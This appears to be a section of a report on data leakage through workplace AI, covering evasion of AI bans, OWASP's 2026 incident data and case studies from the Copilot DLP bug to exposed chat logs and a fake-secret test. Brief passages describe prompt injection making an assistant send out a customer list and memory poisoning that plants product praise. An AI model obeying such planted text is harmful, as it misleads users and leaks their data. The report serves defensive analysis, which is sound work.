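In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a small interview study, blind and low-vision software professionals described secretly using AI at companies that prohibited it. Three used a personal laptop so that nothing would show up on a company device. They felt they had to choose between risking their jobs and working more slowly. One participant with some authority over colleagues had "turned a blind eye" to their colleagues' use. The study can't show how common this is, but it shows why an employer's logs might record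 little AI use after a ban even though employees still use it.

Studies of countries that restricted ChatGPT also found signs of evasion. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023 over privacy concerns, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). *Beyond Code* (2025) shows that searches for "VPN", a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country, rose during the ban and fell back afterwards. A search doesn't prove someone got around the block, and the paper treats this evidence as anecdotal.

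*Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) estimated how many scientific abstracts ChatGPT had polished, using a classifier trained on abstracts before and after polishing. Use was higher in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited, including China. This may be because scientists who write in a second language need such help more, not because of the restriction. A national restriction also differs from a workplace ban because breaking it doesn't usually put someone's job at risk.

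Netskope argues for blocking AI apps and reports that 90% of organisations block at least some. The number of AI apps it tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, but the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight, which Netskope attributes to blocking. However, most people may never have wanted more than a few chatbots, and Netskope's data wouldn't include use on personal phones.

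Harmonic Security argues that blocking AI apps is futile because employees switch to other tools, personal devices or home networks. Netskope recommends blocking apps that are unsafe or have no business purpose while allowing reputable ones. Each company's position suits its product, since Netskope sells software that can block apps and Harmonic Security sells monitoring and warnings. However, Harmonic Security mainly objects to blocking popular chatbots without offering an alternative, so an insurer could reasonably follow both companies' advice by blocking an obscure website that summarises documents and giving its claims handlers a company chatbot.

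The effect of a complete ban with no approved tool is harder to assess. The ban probably reduces the number of people who use AI at work, but those who continue are likely to use personal accounts. If an insurer's employee pastes a customer's medical letter into a personal account, the provider may train on it and the insurer has no record that it left. To find out whether total leakage falls, a company could introduce the ban in some offices before others and combine its monitoring data with anonymous surveys about AI use on phones and home computers.

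## Incident reports and what failed in them

Surveys and monitoring show what employees send to chatbots, but most of what they send causes no known harm. Incident reports start with a known harm, or at least with data in the wrong place, so they can show which control failed. They are a poor guide to how often controls fail, because nobody files a report when a control works.

### The records behind OWASP's 2026 list

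OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for the 2026 edition of its top 10. According to RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection. Neither one is lying* (2026), by one of the list's project leads, the incidents came from three catalogues of software flaws (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) and from AIAAIC, a database of harms involving AI. OWASP then built classifiers to sort the incidents by type of risk. ReversingLabs reports that about one in seven lacked enough detail to be sorted, which left 6,639.

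The incidents counted for a quarter of the final ranking and a vote by practitioners counted for the rest, because the project leads didn't want one unusual year of incidents to override practitioners' judgement. Hundreds of people contributed to the list, but RockCyber puts the number surveyed at about 29, so one voter counted for roughly as much as 690 incidents.

Overall, the practitioners' vote and the incident counts agreed only weakly. RockCyber measures this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two rankings agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the true agreement could be anything from none to moderate. The rankings differed most on misinformation, which practitioners ranked near the bottom but which ranked near the top by incident count.

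According to Invicti, sensitive information disclosure, in second place, was the only entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agreed. RockCyber advises companies to spend money first on risks where the two agree, because they are independent lines of evidence. But they may not be very independent, since practitioners read about the same publicised leaks that end up in the incident databases.

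Many leaks never appear in vulnerability databases because they don't involve a product flaw, as when an employee pastes a contract into ChatGPT. The employer may not know what was leaked. In September 2026, Sapio Research surveyed 400 security decision-makers at large UK and US companies for the security vendor BlackFog, according to LBC's *Sensitive data exposed through workplace AI*. Nearly half said their organisation had exposed sensitive information through AI, but only 48% could produce records of the types of information that had left through AI tools.

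Of the companies that reported an exposure, 77% said it involved a tool they had approved. An employer that approves a tool therefore still has to control what goes into it. The figure doesn't mean approved tools are riskier, because staff probably use them most.

### Why so few prompt injections are on record

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but twelfth by incident count, so incidents alone would have left it out of OWASP's top ten. OWASP explains the gap by saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine).

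If that is right, there should be many failed attempts for each success. Public databases don't record failed attempts, so they can't confirm this. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. His claim and DataFilter's failure against attackers who adapted both fit poorly with the idea that defenders are winning. Tight permissions may still be making many successful injections harmless, but confirming that would also require evidence from inside companies.

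RockCyber attributes this to reporting bias. A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a specific version of a product. Prompt injection often has no faulty version and no patch, and the vendor may not accept that anything is broken. Victims can also miss it, since a model that follows a planted instruction produces a fluent, confident answer instead of an error message. Incidents are also hard to categorize. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out a customer list, whoever classifies the incident could reasonably count it as injection or as disclosure.

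Attackers may also have easier options. Two of the leaks below required only a database that its owner had left open.

Reporting bias is the better-supported explanation because it follows from what the databases are designed to record, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it accounts for. To measure that, companies would have to publish how many injection attempts they see and how many succeed. OWASP's quarterly incident round-ups can't provide this measurement because they include only selected incidents and, according to OWASP (2025), mix documented exploits with researchers' findings.

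### Copilot and the emails marked confidential

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can answer questions from a user's own email and files. A company can label an email "Confidential" and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes anything with that label from Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of such a rule with an email about an invented "Project Bunny". When the rule worked, Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content.

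On January 21, 2026, customers reported that the rule meant to stop Copilot from using labelled emails was failing. A code error let Copilot use those in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, but apparently not in other folders. Microsoft published an advisory on February 3 and was distributing a fix by February 10.

Microsoft told Windows Report that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). The emails were the user's own, so this was a much smaller leak than one between colleagues. But the user's employer had decided the model should not process those emails at all, and the user could have passed on a summary that no longer carried the confidentiality label.

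The software that enforced the policy failed. A stricter policy would not have prevented this, because the existing one already excluded every labelled email. Scrubbing the emails would not have worked either, because people need the full text of their own correspondence. An employer could have caught the failure by putting a labelled dummy email in each folder and regularly asking Copilot about it. Office365ITPros also recommends a Microsoft feature that hides sensitive SharePoint sites from Copilot, but it would not have protected these emails because they were in mailboxes.

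### Uploads that a ban did not stop

Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the US agency CISA, uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to SC Media's *CISA acting director reportedly uploaded sensitive documents to ChatGPT*. The documents were sensitive but not classified. CISA had co-published advice on AI data security that May. Politico first reported the leak in January 2026.

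The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, barred most employees from using ChatGPT, but Gottumukkala had an exception. A CISA spokesperson told MeriTalk that the permission came "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". The uploads set off several automated security warnings, but these evidently did not keep the documents inside the department. The department began investigating whether the uploads had harmed government security.

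The ban was already strict, so the weak point was the exception. It would have been safer to exclude marked documents from the exception, especially if software enforced this. Marked documents are among the easiest for a filter to catch, because "for official use only" is a fixed phrase that a pattern rule can find. Blocking every file that contained the phrase would have stopped these uploads, with no need to assess whether the contents were sensitive.

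In 2023, Samsung employees gave ChatGPT sensitive semiconductor source files to get help with debugging. SC Media's *Leaky chatbots* still uses the incident as an example of accidental disclosure. The code had left the company even if ChatGPT never repeated it. Scrubbing would probably have done little, because source code is hard to recognise, and Agyemang and colleagues found that ordinary redaction tools do badly on company code. An approved coding tool under business terms would have been more useful, because the employees still needed help with debugging.

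### Shared chats in search results

In late July 2025, the journalist Henk van Ess found more than 500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Some contained compromising material about officials and executives, according to RTVI's *IT-эксперт призвал не делиться важной информацией с нейросетями*. Users had often identified themselves, directly or through documents they uploaded. RTVI quotes The Telegraph's explanation that OpenAI had in some cases let search engines find chats.

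Search engines listed the shared pages, so nobody had to attack the model or extract anything from its weights to read them. Opting out of training would not have helped, because it doesn't control who can open a shared link. The more relevant policy was OpenAI's rule about which shared pages search engines could list. If OpenAI had kept all of them out of search results, users could still have sent links to colleagues.

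Scrubbing a chat when it was shared could have removed names and phone numbers, but it would have given less protection to an executive who described a pending deal in enough detail for a competitor to recognise it.

### Chat logs left open

Many people use chatbots through smaller companies that pass their messages to a large provider's model. Chat & Ask AI, an app with more than 50 million users, offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stored the conversations itself. In early 2026, a security researcher gained access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users through a misconfigured database, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*. The researcher examined over a million to confirm the scale. The messages included full chat histories, some with questions about suicide.

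In a similar leak, 302.ai, a Hong Kong service that gives customers access to many companies' models, left 17.6 million files in cloud storage that anyone could open. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that they included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with birth dates and home addresses. Cybernews found the files in early August 2026, and the company closed the storage about a month later, according to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*. There is no evidence that criminals copied the files, but it is unclear how long they had been open.

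Some of the logs came from a customer support chatbot run by a sex doll manufacturer. Its customers had probably never heard of 302.ai, so they had no chance to read its terms or opt out.

Both leaks were failures of ordinary access control that a correctly configured database would have prevented. Masking names and addresses before storage would have reduced the harm, but a long history of intimate questions can still identify someone. Deleting logs after a short period would have protected more, because it removes every kind of content, including details that no detector recognises.

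### Two million prompts with fake secrets

From July to November 2026, HD Moore of the security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. He sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, access keys and web addresses. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* explains that no legitimate system had a reason to use these, so any attempt to do so meant someone had seen the prompt. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of Ars Technica's report, Moore put each secret in a single request to one provider, so he could tell where it had leaked.

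He found signs that attackers had compromised at least three companies that host models. They took a few hundred keys for Amazon's cloud service, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The hosts had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers were copying data as requests entered the system. Real customers' prompts passed through the same systems.

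Intermediaries were another weak point, because several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with standard logging functions. Moore sent identical requests containing secrets to the same model through different resellers and saw which routes led to someone using the secrets.

The experiment also tested privacy settings, which outsiders can rarely do. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret web addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the share was about two-thirds. Opening an address doesn't prove that anyone stored the prompt, since software might follow a link while processing the request. But Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that some test links were opened days later despite a zero-retention setting, so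 somebody must have kept at least the link.

These results don't show that all providers leak prompts. Moore recommends running models on a company's own machines or, if that isn't possible, dealing directly with a major provider instead of an intermediary.

Scrubbing the prompts would have helped a great deal against the key thieves, who could use only what the prompts contained. Access keys have recognisable formats, although ordinary redaction tools still miss some. A stricter promise from the provider would not have helped, because zero retention is already about as strict as such promises get, and the customer's choice of supplier mattered more.

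### Secrets in encrypted reasoning

Sanitization can also fail because the tool can't read the text it is supposed to clean. Providers encrypt a model's written reasoning before passing it to the customer's application. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Flaw in Major AI APIs Exposes Hidden Reasoning and Sensitive Data* (2026), researchers found a flaw in August 2026 that let weaker models recover the reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including passwords and access keys. Public logs exposed thousands of private items this way.

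A scrubber that searches a log for passwords will miss any inside an encrypted block, so a developer who ran one before publishing the log could have believed it was clean. Deleting the encrypted blocks would have protected the passwords, and so would a rule against publishing raw logs. Removing the passwords before the model read them would have protected them even if the developer later published everything.

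### Recommendation poisoning

Poisoning outside the laboratory can have a commercial purpose. *Top GenAI security resources* (Sergey, 2026), a digest for the security company Adversa AI, notes that in February 2026 Microsoft discovered widespread recommendation poisoning, in which someone plants text that makes an assistant favour a particular product or company.

An assistant with memory is especially vulnerable. If a web page about accounting software causes it to save a note that the vendor is trustworthy, the note can influence its advice months later, when the user asks which package to buy. The user sees an ordinary recommendation and has no reason to connect it with the page.

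Scrubbing private data does not stop a company from planting false praise in an application's saved notes, because the attack works without any private data leaving the system. A filter for hidden instructions could delete the command to save the note but would probably let the praise through. A rule against planting such text is hard to enforce against companies that profit from it. The application's developer has more control, and could make the application save notes only from what users write, show users each new note and record where it came from.

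Finding widespread attempts doesn't show how many purchases or opinions they changed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare recommendations from assistants that had saved the planted notes with those from otherwise identical assistants that had not.

### The cases against the controls

The dates are those of the leak, discovery or test. The last column gives measures that go beyond cleaning data or setting rules.

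| Case | Would better sanitization have helped? | Would a stricter policy have helped? | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung source code, 2023 | Little, because code is hard to redact | Possibly, if software enforced it | An approved coding tool |
| CISA uploads, summer 2025 | Yes, by blocking files with the official marking | Yes, by excluding marked files from the exception | An approved tool for internal documents |
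| ChatGPT chats in search results, July 2025 | Partly, by removing names before sharing | Yes, if OpenAI had kept shared chats out of search engines | A clear warning before sharing |
| Copilot and confidential emails, January 2026 | No | No, the rule already excluded these emails | Regular tests with labelled dummy emails |
| Chat & Ask AI, early 2026 | Partly, by masking before storage | Yes, through shorter retention | Access control on the database |
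| Recommendation poisoning, February 2026 | Partly, against instructions but not false praise | Yes, through limits on what the assistant saves | Letting users inspect and delete notes |
| 302.ai, August 2026 | Partly, by masking before storage | Yes, through shorter retention | Access control on the storage |
| Encrypted reasoning, August 2026 | Yes, by deleting whole blocks or removing secrets from the input | Yes, by not publishing raw logs | A fix by the model providers |
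| Fake secrets in prompts, July–November 2026 | Yes, for keys and passwords | Not through zero-retention terms, but possibly through rules on suppliers | Keys that expire quickly; models on the company's own machines |
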